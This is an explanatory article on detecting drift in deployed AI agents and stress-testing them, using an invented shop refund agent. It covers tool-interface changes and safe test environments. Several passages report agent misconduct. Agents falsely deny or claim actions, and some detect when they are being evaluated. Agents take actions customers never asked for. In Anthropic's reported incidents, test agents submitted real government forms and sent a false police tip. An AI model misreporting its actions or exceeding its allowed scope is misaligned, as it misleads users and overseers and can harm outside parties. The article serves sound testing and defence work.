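# Monitoring deployed AI agents for drift and stress testing them against changes in data and tools

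## What an AI agent is made of and how each part can change

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and pay out money. An agent that behaved well in testing can behave differently a month after release because the supplier has updated the model, an engineer has edited the instructions, or customers have started to ask for other things. Drift is a lasting change in the agent's behaviour or in the conditions it works under. Teams stress test the agent by running it under deliberately harder or changed conditions, and they monitor it in use to detect drift.

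### One refund, step by step

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is a large set of trained numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the software around it. It supplies the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), runs the loop of calls, trims the text when it grows too long, and fixes settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. This description is slightly incomplete for someone who has to keep an agent working, because the tools, the data, the memory carried between conversations, and the users also shape what the agent does. Each of these can change while the model and the harness stay the same.

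An invented example shows where each part acts. An online shop for household goods uses an agent to handle refund requests. Shop policy allows a refund within 30 days of delivery and requires a staff member to approve any refund over $100. The agent has six tools: `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `fetch_policy`, `process_refund`, `escalate_to_human` and `send_confirmation`. A customer writes that a $64 kettle delivered 12 days ago is leaking.

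1. The harness gathers the text that the model will read: the system prompt, the definitions of the six tools, a memory note from an earlier conversation ("prefers store credit") and the customer's message.
2. The model responds with a request to call `verify_identity`. It cannot run anything itself, so the harness makes the call and adds the result to the text.
3. The model reads the longer text and asks for `get_order`. The order database returns the price and the delivery date.
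4. `fetch_policy` searches the shop's documents and returns the paragraph on faulty goods.
5. The model asks for `process_refund` with the order number and the amount, and the payment service moves $64.
6. `send_confirmation` sends a receipt, the model writes a reply, and the harness stores a new memory note. If the customer answers, the loop starts again.

Step 5 differs in kind from the other steps because deleting the conversation afterwards does not bring the money back. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes the same point about all agents that write to outside systems.

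*SoK* (2026), by Jiang, Li and colleagues, defines a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no decision-making of its own. The model is given the tool's name, description, arguments and place in the list, but never the code behind it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, each tool definition includes a name, a description and a schema of expected parameters. Servers that offer change notifications should also tell connected clients when the list of tools changes. The wording that a model works from can therefore change on someone else's server, even when the team running the agent has released nothing.

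A trace is the ordered record of an agent's model calls, tool calls, results and final outcome. It includes the outcome because what the agent tells the user may be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. An agent can also deny an action it took. In an exploratory analysis of agents in a simulated retail bank, *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) found that in 26% of rule violations the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done, so someone reading only the chat would have recorded a correct refusal.

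### Six kinds of change

To show that an agent has drifted, a team needs to compare its behaviour with a baseline, the recorded behaviour of a named version. For the refund agent, the version name must identify the model, system prompt, tool definitions, settings, policy documents and state of the memory, because if any of these changes, the team is comparing two different systems.

| Kind of change | What changes | On the refund agent |
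|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The inputs or documents the agent receives | A bad batch of kettles takes complaints about leaks from a few a week to half the queue |
| Concept drift | The right response to the same input | The shop cuts the refund window from 30 days to 14, so the agent should now refuse a request on day 20 |
| Interface drift | The tool interface, while the tool does the same job | The payments team renames `process_refund` and rewrites its description |
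| Model change | The model that the harness calls | The supplier puts a newer model behind the same name |
| Harness change | Instructions, context handling, settings or retry rules | An engineer saves money by keeping fewer past messages in the text |
| Within-session drift | Behaviour during one long conversation | After forty messages from an insistent customer, the agent grants a refund it would have refused at the start |

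Some changes are hard to classify. If `get_order` starts returning prices in euros, the tool interface may look the same, but the $100 limit now applies to the wrong currency. *What is model drift?* (Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, 2024) lists such a switch separately as an upstream data change, but here it counts as data drift. Predictable change is also hard to classify. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not count it as drift, because hotter summers and cooler winters are part of the pattern. A shop's returns rise every January, so the sensible baseline for January is the previous January.

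Changes also differ in speed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes abrupt drift from incremental drift, where the distribution moves smoothly, and from gradual drift, where old and new conditions alternate for a while. A supplier that moves customers to a new model a tenth at a time causes gradual drift, and for some weeks the same request may get the old or the new model's behaviour.

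### P(x), P(y|x) and an agent that changes its own inputs

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) traces the statistics of drift to Page's 1954 work on continuous inspection, where the task was to detect from a stream of measurements that a process had left its normal state. Machine learning researchers later also asked which relationship had changed.

Write x for an input and y for the correct response to it. As *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) sets out, their joint probability splits into two factors:

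P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

The first factor, P(x), describes which inputs arrive, and a change in it is called data drift or virtual drift. The second, P(y|x), describes which response is right for a given input, and a change in it is called concept drift or real drift. Hinder and colleagues cover both by saying that a process drifts if there is a positive probability that its distributions at two randomly chosen times differ. They show that this is equivalent to statistical dependence between data and time, which means that knowing the date helps predict what the data look like.

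In this example, x is the number of days since delivery, and every other condition for a refund holds. At first, 10% of requests arrive between day 15 and day 30. If customers become slower and that share rises to 40%, P(x) has changed, but all of those requests still deserve a refund, so an unchanged agent makes no errors. If the shop instead cuts the refund window to 14 days, the mix of requests stays the same, but the probability that a refund is right on days 15 to 30 falls from 1 to 0. The unchanged agent is then wrong on 10% of all requests, and nothing in the inputs shows it. If both changes happen together, it is wrong on 40%.

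This scheme is hard to apply to an agent, first because it is unclear what counts as x. The refund agent reads the policy through `fetch_policy`. The new refund window is concept drift if x is only the customer's message. If x is everything the model reads, it includes the policy text, so the same change is data drift and P(y|x) stays the same. The dangerous period is after the rule changes but before the document is updated, because the agent is still reading the old rule.

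The second difficulty is that an agent's actions alter its later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyzed this effect in controllers that learn by imitating an expert, for instance at steering a car in a racing game. A controller that errs with probability ε on the situations an expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps, because one error may lead it into situations that the expert never demonstrated. With ε = 0.01 and T = 10, that is up to one expected mistake per task, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed at ε. This is the worst case. Expected mistakes grow only linearly in T if ε is measured on situations that the controller itself reaches and a few steps can repair a mistake. The formula doesn't predict how many mistakes language models will make,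 since they can often recover by trying again, but the same mechanism can affect the refund agent. Suppose the model copies one digit of the order number wrongly. `get_order` then returns another of the customer's purchases, a blender delivered 50 days ago, and the agent refuses the refund. That refusal is correct for the blender, so only the first step was wrong. A chart of the orders that the agent looks up would also show more old orders, which could be mistaken for a change in the customers.

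A slower loop runs through the customers themselves. *Performative Prediction* (2020) named the case in which acting on a model's predictions changes the outcomes, which then looks like an outside shift in the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix the two sources in one line:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ

Here θ is the deployed model, D(θ) is the distribution that the model itself causes, Pₜ is the distribution that the outside world supplies at time t, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets their shares. If the refund agent is lenient about day 31 and customers tell each other, the extra late requests come from D(θ). Extra late requests caused by a postal strike come from Pₜ. The count of late requests looks the same in both cases, but a stricter agent would reverse only the increase caused by leniency. The shop would probably need an experiment to estimate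 αₜ, such as using a stricter agent for some customers and not for others.

Xie addresses these difficulties by treating the whole interaction as the unit of analysis. Xie records each step as a prompt, a response and the feedback that followed, and treats each response as conditional on the history before it. A change in the interaction may then come from the prompts, the model, the document search, the tools, the feedback loop or the refusal policy.

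### Fixed weights, changed behaviour

Changing an agent's harness can change its behavior even if the model's weights stay the same. Huyut gave four models 156 cases each under five harnesses. One model handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it could reach the bank's manual only through a search tool, and 93.6% when a second instance of the same model reviewed every action. Across all four models, the share of fee refund cases handled correctly ranged from 87% with a long customer history in the text to 96% with the reviewer. The choice of harness made no detectable difference for another model, but the test of whether the effect varies by model did not reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

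Studies of coding agents also report large gaps between harnesses, but chance explains some of them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three commonly used harnesses, then reran every model with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did simply rerunning the model. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit a length limit, and led by 14 points with another. Together with Huyut's results, this suggests that replacing one complete harness with another often has little effect, while changing what the model can read or who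 checks its actions can have a substantial one. Popular harnesses change often, with more than two releases a day by a count that Liu and Han cite.

Memory can have the same effect without a release. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the parameters that agents pass to their tools after neutral and after biased memories. The biased memories shifted the parameters in every model tested, even when they made up a small share of what the agent retrieved. For example, the kettle customer's old note about store credit could lead the agent to issue credit to someone who had asked for cash. The accumulating conversation can also cause drift within a single session. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of assistants for older adults, drift was worst in sessions on physical wellness, one of six session types. In those sessions it rose from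 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% about two-thirds of the way through.

A changed agent may perform as well as before, or better. Huyut's reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. One change can also improve some behavior and worsen other behavior. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that the text of a long coding session made models break formatting rules when they answered without tools, though newer models often still followed them. The same text made the models' tool arguments more accurate. After a model update, the refund agent might read the policy before it looks up the order, which would change every trace but no refunds. A difference from the baseline is a reason to check the outcomes, and whether anyone needs to act depends on them.

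### Stress testing and monitoring

Engineers stress test a part by loading it beyond normal use until its weak points show. Bank supervisors stress test a bank by working out whether it would survive a hypothetical recession. In both cases, the testers choose the conditions in advance to learn what would happen under them.

To test an agent, evaluators turn each chosen condition into a scenario, which is a test case with a starting state, a task, a simulated user or environment, and a rule for judging the outcome. In an example from Anthropic, a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that it paid no more than $100, and that the refund was processed in the database. A judge, which is a language model that scores another system's output, rates whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. A stress test runs a set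 of such scenarios under worse conditions, such as a payment service that times out or a policy document that contradicts itself.

Monitoring measures what happens under conditions that nobody chose. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines it broadly as any measurement, continuous or not, taken once a system is at least partly in operation.

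A stress test can cover events that have not happened yet or are too rare to wait for. For example, the shop can test what its agent does when `process_refund` reports success but pays nothing. The shop knows the right answer beforehand and can rerun the scenario with one part changed, which gives it a fair chance of finding the cause of a failure. But the test covers only scenarios that somebody thought of. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so an agent that behaves well in a test may not behave well in use.

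Monitoring finds problems that the scenario writers missed, such as a new trick for claiming a refund twice or an unannounced model update. It finds them after they have affected customers, as happened to Claude's users in the regressions of 2025 and 2026. There is also rarely a correct answer to compare the agent's live output with. Participants in NIST's workshops named missing reference data and the difficulty of setting baselines among their main obstacles. If wrong refusals rise in the same week as a new model, a new courier and a holiday, the shop cannot identify the cause from the live figures alone, but it can turn the failed requests into scenarios and rerun them with the old model.

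## Choosing the failures to look for and writing test scenarios

An agent can fail in more ways than any team can test. Test design therefore starts from the failures that would cost the most and works back to the conditions that could produce them:

1. List the harms and costly errors.
2. Trace each one back to the conditions that could cause it.
3. Turn the conditions into factors, each with a few levels.
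4. Choose which combinations of levels to run.
5. For each combination, write the starting state, the task, the simulated user and the pass rule.
6. Check that someone can solve each scenario.

### From harms to conditions

The shop's list might include paying money it does not owe, paying the same refund twice, refusing a valid claim, showing one customer's order to another, and promising something the shop will not honour. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a false promise, in which a Canadian airline's chatbot offered customers nonexistent discounts and the airline was liable. The shop can reverse a wrong refusal the next day but may never recover a wrong payment, so wrong payments deserve more scenarios.

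The next step is to list possible causes of each harm. The agent could pay twice if a customer asks again in a new conversation, or if the payment service moves the money and then reports an error. It could make a payment for the wrong order if the account has two similar purchases.

Records of other agents' failures can extend the list. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand, from three models working on files and databases, and found four recurring types of failure. The models acted without checking first, for instance by guessing a database's layout; replaced something missing with a plausible substitute; were misled by irrelevant data; and, during heavy tasks, produced malformed tool calls or got stuck in loops. Newer models may fail less often in these ways, but each type still suggests a test. To check for substitution, the shop can have a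 customer quote an order number that does not exist and see whether the agent refunds the nearest match.

### From conditions to combinations

A factor is a condition that the tester varies, and its levels are the values it takes. Five factors for a customer with a leaking kettle could be:

- days since delivery: 12, 30 or 31
- price: $64, $100 or $140
- the customer's story: true, with a wrong delivery date, or with a false claim that staff have approved the refund
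- the account: one kettle, two similar kettles, or a kettle that the shop has already refunded
- what `fetch_policy` returns: the current policy, the current policy and an expired one, or nothing

When a rule has a cutoff, the scenarios include several values on both sides of it, because an agent that applies a 30-day limit correctly on day 12 may still get day 31 wrong. Five factors with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Each combination needs several runs, since the same agent can pass once and fail the next time.

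Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of levels appears together in some scenario. Five factors form 10 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, which makes 90 pairs to cover. One scenario covers 10 of them at once. No set of fewer than nine scenarios can work, because any two factors alone need nine. These eleven cover all 90:

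| | Days | Price | Story | Account | Policy search | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $64 | true | one kettle | current | pay |
| 2 | 12 | $100 | wrong date | already refunded | current and expired | refuse |
| 3 | 30 | $64 | wrong date | two kettles | nothing | escalate |
| 4 | 31 | $100 | true | two kettles | current and expired | refuse |
| 5 | 30 | $140 | wrong date | one kettle | current and expired | escalate |
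| 6 | 30 | $100 | claims approval | two kettles | current | pay |
| 7 | 12 | $140 | claims approval | two kettles | nothing | escalate |
| 8 | 31 | $64 | claims approval | already refunded | current and expired | refuse |
| 9 | 30 | $140 | true | already refunded | nothing | refuse |
| 10 | 31 | $100 | claims approval | one kettle | nothing | escalate |
| 11 | 31 | $140 | wrong date | already refunded | current | refuse |

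The shop has to settle the rules that determine the outcomes before it can grade anything. Here, the agent never refunds the same kettle twice. For any other request, it escalates if it finds no policy, refuses after day 30, escalates refunds above $100, and pays the rest.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The five factors have 270 possible triples of levels, and eleven scenarios can cover at most 110 of them. Suppose the expired policy let staff approve refunds verbally. An agent might then pay $140 to a customer who falsely claims approval, but only if it also finds the expired document. No row in the table combines a $140 refund, a false claim of approval and the expired document.

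One condition can also hide another. Only row 11 has a $140 kettle returned on day 31. The shop has already refunded that kettle, so if the agent correctly refuses, the testers cannot tell whether it noticed the date or the price. The team should look for such rows and add a scenario without the masking condition. It also has to rearrange the set if two levels cannot occur together in reality.

An agent's pass rate on these scenarios does not estimate its success rate with customers, because hard conditions are much more common in the scenarios than in the shop's queue. The agent should pay in only two of the eleven rows, so an agent that could not pay at all would still leave the payment records correct in the other nine.

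### One complete scenario

The missing triple warrants its own scenario because it could cost the shop $140 each time. The scenario needs enough detail that two people would set it up and grade it the same way.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The clock is fixed at June 20. The account holds one kettle, priced at $140 and delivered on June 8, with no refund and no approval on record. The document store holds the current policy, which requires a recorded approval above $100, and an expired policy that accepts a verbal one. The agent's memory is empty. |
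| Task | The customer writes that the kettle leaks, gives the order number and asks for the money back today. |
| Simulated user | The customer answers identity questions correctly and claims that "Dana from support" approved the refund by phone. The customer repeats this claim up to twice if the agent hesitates, and accepts a handover to staff. |
| Final state | The payment records show no new payment. There is one open escalation for this order, and nothing else has changed. |
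| Required path | `verify_identity` succeeds before the agent calls `get_order`. |
| Forbidden | Any call to `process_refund`, even one that fails, and any message telling the customer that the refund is approved or paid. |
| Limit | The run stops after ten customer replies and counts as a failure. |

A twin scenario has the same conversation but starts with Dana's approval on record, so the agent should pay the refund. An agent that escalates every large refund passes the original scenario but fails the twin.

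Before using the pair, someone should solve both scenarios by hand with the agent's own tools and run the grader on the result. In an unsolvable scenario, a careful agent fails through no fault of its own, and a less careful one may look for a way around the obstacle. They should also run the grader on a script that does nothing and confirm that the script fails. Published tests have needed this kind of check. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announced corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in the company's older tests. An audit by Amazon prompted many of these corrections.

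### τ-bench and its successors

Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024, and it has become the best-known test of this kind. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test uses tools to work on a database while following a written policy. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes a task only if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain certain required pieces of text. The successor to τ-bench, τ²-bench, also lets the simulated customer use tools. τ³-bench adds voice calls and a banking domain in which the agent has to find the rules itself.

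The banking tasks are much harder. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* describes a store of 698 documents. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 of the documents. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The agent has to recognise that the policies on disputes and credit limits interact, carry out the procedures in the right order, and later reject a customer claim that contradicts policy.

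At the launch in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the banking tasks on the first try, while leading models regularly passed more than 80% in the older domains. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, and the share of tasks the best model passed in all four tries rose from 9.3% to 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking*, an undated ranking, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5% as the top three. Artificial Analysis ran these tests separately, so part of the rise since GPT-5.5 may come from a different setup.

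At launch, the best result was still only about 40% when Sierra gave the models the exact documents they needed. The models therefore had trouble applying several rules together as well as finding them. Sierra adds that weak agents search once at the start, while strong ones search again when the customer brings up something new. The refund shop could test for this by having a customer mention halfway through that the leaking kettle caused a burn. It should also run its scenarios against the full document store, because giving the agent the right paragraph makes the test easier than real use.

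*𝜏³-Bench* reports that agents on voice calls often failed at authentication because they misheard one letter of a name or code, and every later step then went wrong. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents on the same tasks.

### Writing the simulated user

A simulated user with too much information can help the agent without anyone noticing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, gives its simulator a private brief and shows it only the messages a real customer would see, not tool calls, tool results or the agent's reasoning. The simulator cannot end the conversation, and a run stops after at most ten follow-up messages. The paper uses the same simulator for every agent, because otherwise a change in the simulated customer could look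 like a change in the agent. For the same reason, the refund shop should record the simulator's model and brief in its baseline.

The brief also determines which failures can appear. *T1-Bench* (2026) limits its simulated customers to requests that the available tools can resolve and steers them towards finishing efficiently. This suits a test of ordinary tasks, but it leaves out people who ask for things they cannot have. *FraudBench* (2026) covers such people in banking. An adversarial caller tries to obtain something unsafe, and the agent can succeed by refusing, escalating or keeping a fraud control in place. The refund agent needs to be tested with both kinds of customer, because scenarios with only dishonest customers cannot detect an agent that has started to refuse honest ones.

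Simulated customers also differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and reports that they behaved differently from language models in the same role. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. This should affect a comparison of two agent versions less than a forecast of success with real customers, unless the simulator suits one version better. Staff can check for this by playing the customer in a sample of scenarios and comparing their results with the simulator's.

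### Grading the final state, the path and forbidden actions

The most reliable evidence of what an agent did is usually the state it leaves behind. The grader should compare the whole database with the expected one, including the parts that should not have changed. Sierra found that many models carried out the expected actions and then took one the customer had not asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. A grader that checked only for the replacement card would have passed those runs.

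Some failures don't show in the final state of the database. The refund agent might open another customer's order and then correct itself, or try to pay $140 and have the payment service reject the call. To catch these failures, the grader has to read the trace. Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this with assertions, short pieces of code that compare a recorded step with the expected one and stop the test if they differ. Their tests can run automatically after every change to the agent. They can also replace the model with a mock, which returns scripted responses. This checks whether the harness handles a given response correctly, but not how often the real model would produce it.

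Path rules can easily become too strict. Roig graded only outcomes, so a model could use any tool that got the right answer. A rule that fixed the sequence of every call would fail the refund agent for reading the policy before the customer's order instead of after it, even though this harms nobody. The shop should therefore require a step only where its policy does, as with checking identity before opening an order.

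A forbidden action should be enough to fail a run, even if the result is correct. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports on ShellBench, which tests personal assistants on tasks such as sorting out bills and calendars. About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the correct result still broke at least one safety criterion. Averaging outcome and safety into one score would hide these cases. The refund scenario should pass only if the final state, the path and the messages are all acceptable, and the report should show which failed. Code can check most of this, but a person or a judge may need to decide whether a message falsely implies approval.

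### Where scenarios come from

Past incidents make good scenarios because the failure has already happened and someone knows what harm it did. But there are few of them, and they reflect the agent and customers of that time. Experts can add events that have never occurred. For example, the payments team knows which errors its service can return, and an experienced refund clerk knows the tricks customers use, but experts leave out whatever they take for granted.

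Production traces show what customers ask, including their spelling mistakes and half-remembered order numbers. ShellBench drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. To turn a trace into a scenario, the team has to remove personal data, rebuild the database as it was at the time and decide what the right outcome would have been. The agent may have acted wrongly, so the team can't safely use its actions as the answer key. Traces also contain little about customers who gave up and left.

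Language models can write thousands of scenarios cheaply, but a study of bank stress tests suggests the models should not decide how severe the scenarios are. Soleimani (2026), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, had two models write severe economic scenarios for the G7 countries. Each model received 840 requests, covering every combination of seven countries, 30 prompts and four choices of background material. Prompt wording explained more of the variation in severity than any other factor. The prompts set a range for how far growth should fall short, and when Soleimani removed that range, the recessions in GPT-5.6-luna's scenarios became 1.6 percentage points milder.

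The usual checks would not have revealed this. An automatic plausibility filter rejected only 0.2% of GPT-5.6-luna's scenarios, and Soleimani points out that passing the filter does not make a scenario realistic. How dramatic the story sounded was only weakly related to the size of the numbers. The other model, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, wrote scenarios whose stated changes contradicted their own figures in 90% of cases. Soleimani recommends fixing the severity first and then having the model write a story to match.

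The study did not test agents, but a prompt that asks for "difficult refund requests" could easily have the same problem. The model might write furious customers who sound difficult but whose claims are easy to resolve. The shop should choose the levels itself, for example day 31, $140 and a false claim of approval, and ask the model only for the customer's words. Code can then confirm that the dates in the message and the database match the chosen levels. Counting the scenarios at each level will show whether the generator has shifted towards milder ones. Benchmark builders already generate whole tasks automatically. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), for example, uses a system called IntellAgent to produce tasks with a user scenario, a starting database and the expected behaviour.

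In adaptive search, the tester uses each result to choose the next case. If the refund agent hesitates over an account with two kettles, the next scenario might have three, or two with the same price. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define what such a search looks for. Let S be a group of requests that makes up at least a share ε of all requests, and let V(S) be the agent's average score on that group. S is a failure mode if

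V(S) < q

where q is the lowest acceptable score. With ε = 2% and q = 90%, a group that makes up 3% of requests and that the agent handles correctly 80% of the time is a failure mode. The overall score could still be above 95%.

Finding one failure mode proves that the agent is not robust in this sense, but finding none proves much less, because the tester may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues show that passing certifies the agent only if the search would eventually find any existing failure mode, and then only as the number of tests grows. Testers also cannot use the results to estimate average performance, because the search seeks out hard cases. Testers who stop as soon as the results look bad will sometimes reject a good agent by chance. Zhou and colleagues control this risk with e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that remain valid whenever the tester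 stops. Their method sometimes reaches a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

The five sources make up for each other's gaps. A small team could start with its incidents and its experts' worst cases, add a random sample of production requests to represent ordinary customers, and then generate variations in wording and use adaptive search to probe weak spots. It should record the source of each scenario and report results for the random sample separately, because only that sample reveals much about everyday performance.

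### Keeping tests away from the real world

A test agent with a live payment key can send real money. Anthropic described several similar accidents in its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one evaluation, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not open, or the model accidentally closed it, it went to the government's website and submitted the real form. This happened several times, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page.

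The same model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour.

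After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for evaluators. The test environment should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the environment. Evaluators should verify this setup before each evaluation and confirm that every task is solvable, because agents often look for another route when a target is offline. A monitor given the limits of the exercise should watch the run and end it if the agent crosses them.

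Anthropic also advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". In the earlier incidents, evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. In one case, the invented target also shared its name with a real website.

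These practices are for models that run with reduced safeguards against hacking. A refund test carries less risk, but most of the practices are easy for the shop to follow. `process_refund` should write to a copy of the payment records, and `send_confirmation` should deliver to a mailbox that only the testers can read. `escalate_to_human` should open a ticket in a test queue, so that no one on the support team acts on it. The environment should contain no production passwords. Before each run, a script can try to reach the real payment service and cancel the run if it connects.

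The copies should return the same fields, delays and error messages as the real services, so that they do not reveal to the model that it is being tested. The shop can make the copies as realistic as it likes, provided that the network blocks every route out of the test environment, so that safety does not depend only on the agent behaving well.

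## Testing an agent against changed tool interfaces

Once the shop has safe copies of its tools, it can change them and watch what the agent does. The mildest change alters only the text that presents a tool to the model, not what the tool does. If the payments team renames the `amount` field, an ordinary program written to send `amount` will keep sending it and fail every time. An agent may switch to the new name on its own, because it reads the tool definitions afresh in each conversation. But it may also start to fail because someone added a tool it doesn't need.

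### How a model turns text into a call

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, point out that the harness chooses which program runs a call only after the model has written the call. The model has only the tool's text to work from.

A correct tool call depends on how well the tool's description and schema fit the request. Suppose the description of `process_refund` is "Returns money for a delivered order" and its schema requires `order_number` and `amount`. The model matches the customer's complaint to the description, takes the field names from the schema and fills in the values from the conversation. If the payments team renames `amount`, the model may still copy the old name from the system prompt, an example or an earlier call. If another team adds a tool with a similar description, the model may call that one instead.

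Such changes are common over a tool's lifetime. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the release histories of 515 MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and dropped another 22.1%. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) covers 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry over 89 days. Only about 12% of their descriptors changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes.

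### Three changes to one refund tool

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, write a tool interface as

I = (d, s, C)

where d is the description, s is the argument schema and C is the set of tools that the model can see. They build a change Δ from three edits, applied from right to left:

Δ = δ_C ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d

Each edit changes one part of a tool's interface but not what the tool does. The correct call also stays the same, except for any renamed fields.

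| Edit | On the refund agent |
|---|---|
| δ_d, description | The description gains an outdated example that uses `order_id` and `total`, although the schema still requires `order_number` and `amount` |
| δ_s, schema | `amount` becomes `refund_amount` |
| δ_C, visible tools | A seventh tool appears, `adjust_order_balance`, described as "Returns money or credit on an order" |

The main experiment tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on two sets of tasks. DICE-300 has 300 conversations between several people, and the model must infer one tool call from each. BFCL-200 has 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The changes to DICE-300 were mild and included one distractor, an added tool with an overlapping description. The changes to BFCL-200 included three distractors and more kinds of edits to descriptions and schemas.

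With the changed interfaces, accuracy on DICE-300 fell from about 76% to 72%. On BFCL-200 it was 58%, with 84 tasks failed. The model had solved 45 of those 84 tasks on the original interface and failed the other 39 there too, so its original accuracy was at most 80.5%.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues then applied each edit to DICE-300 separately. The description edits lowered the score by 1.3 percentage points, the schema edits by 0.7 and the distractor by 4.7. All of them together lowered it by 5.0, so the distractor accounted for nearly all of the drop. Every DICE-300 task originally offered the model only one tool, so adding the distractor meant the model had to choose between tools for the first time. Adding a distractor to a set of six tools may lower the score less.

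The distractor also rarely led the model to make a well-formed call to the wrong tool. Of the 22 DICE-300 tasks that the changes broke, 20 ended in an invalid or incomplete call. Stronger models may be less affected by the changes, since GPT-4o-mini's score on BFCL-200 fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

### Validation and one repair

Because most of the broken calls were malformed, ordinary code could catch them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call their method SchemaShield-Lite. It needs no retraining, and on the refund agent it would work like this after the renaming of `amount`:

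1. The model asks for `process_refund` with `order_number` 8841 and `amount` 64.
2. A validator compares the call with the current schema and reports that the required field `refund_amount` is missing. The harness holds the call back, so the payment service never receives it.
3. If the call names no tool, the harness first asks the model to choose again from the visible tools.
4. The harness sends the model the conversation, the failed call, the list of errors and a card that gives the tool's name, description, required fields and types in a standard layout. It asks for one corrected call to the same tool.
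5. The model replies with `refund_amount` 64. The harness runs the call if it is valid and otherwise hands the case to staff.

The last handover is an addition for the shop, since the experiment only scored calls and never ran them.

Repair raised accuracy to 81.3% on DICE-300 and 80.5% on BFCL-200. It recovered 19 of the 22 DICE-300 tasks and 33 of the 45 BFCL-200 tasks that the changes had broken, and it broke no calls that were already correct. It also fixed 10 DICE-300 tasks and 12 BFCL-200 tasks that the model had failed on the original interface, so part of the gain is unrelated to drift.

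A second attempt might have helped by itself. To check, the researchers ran two simpler methods alongside the repair:

| | Under drift | Same prompt again | Told that the call was invalid and given the tool names | Validation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-300 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% | 81.3% |
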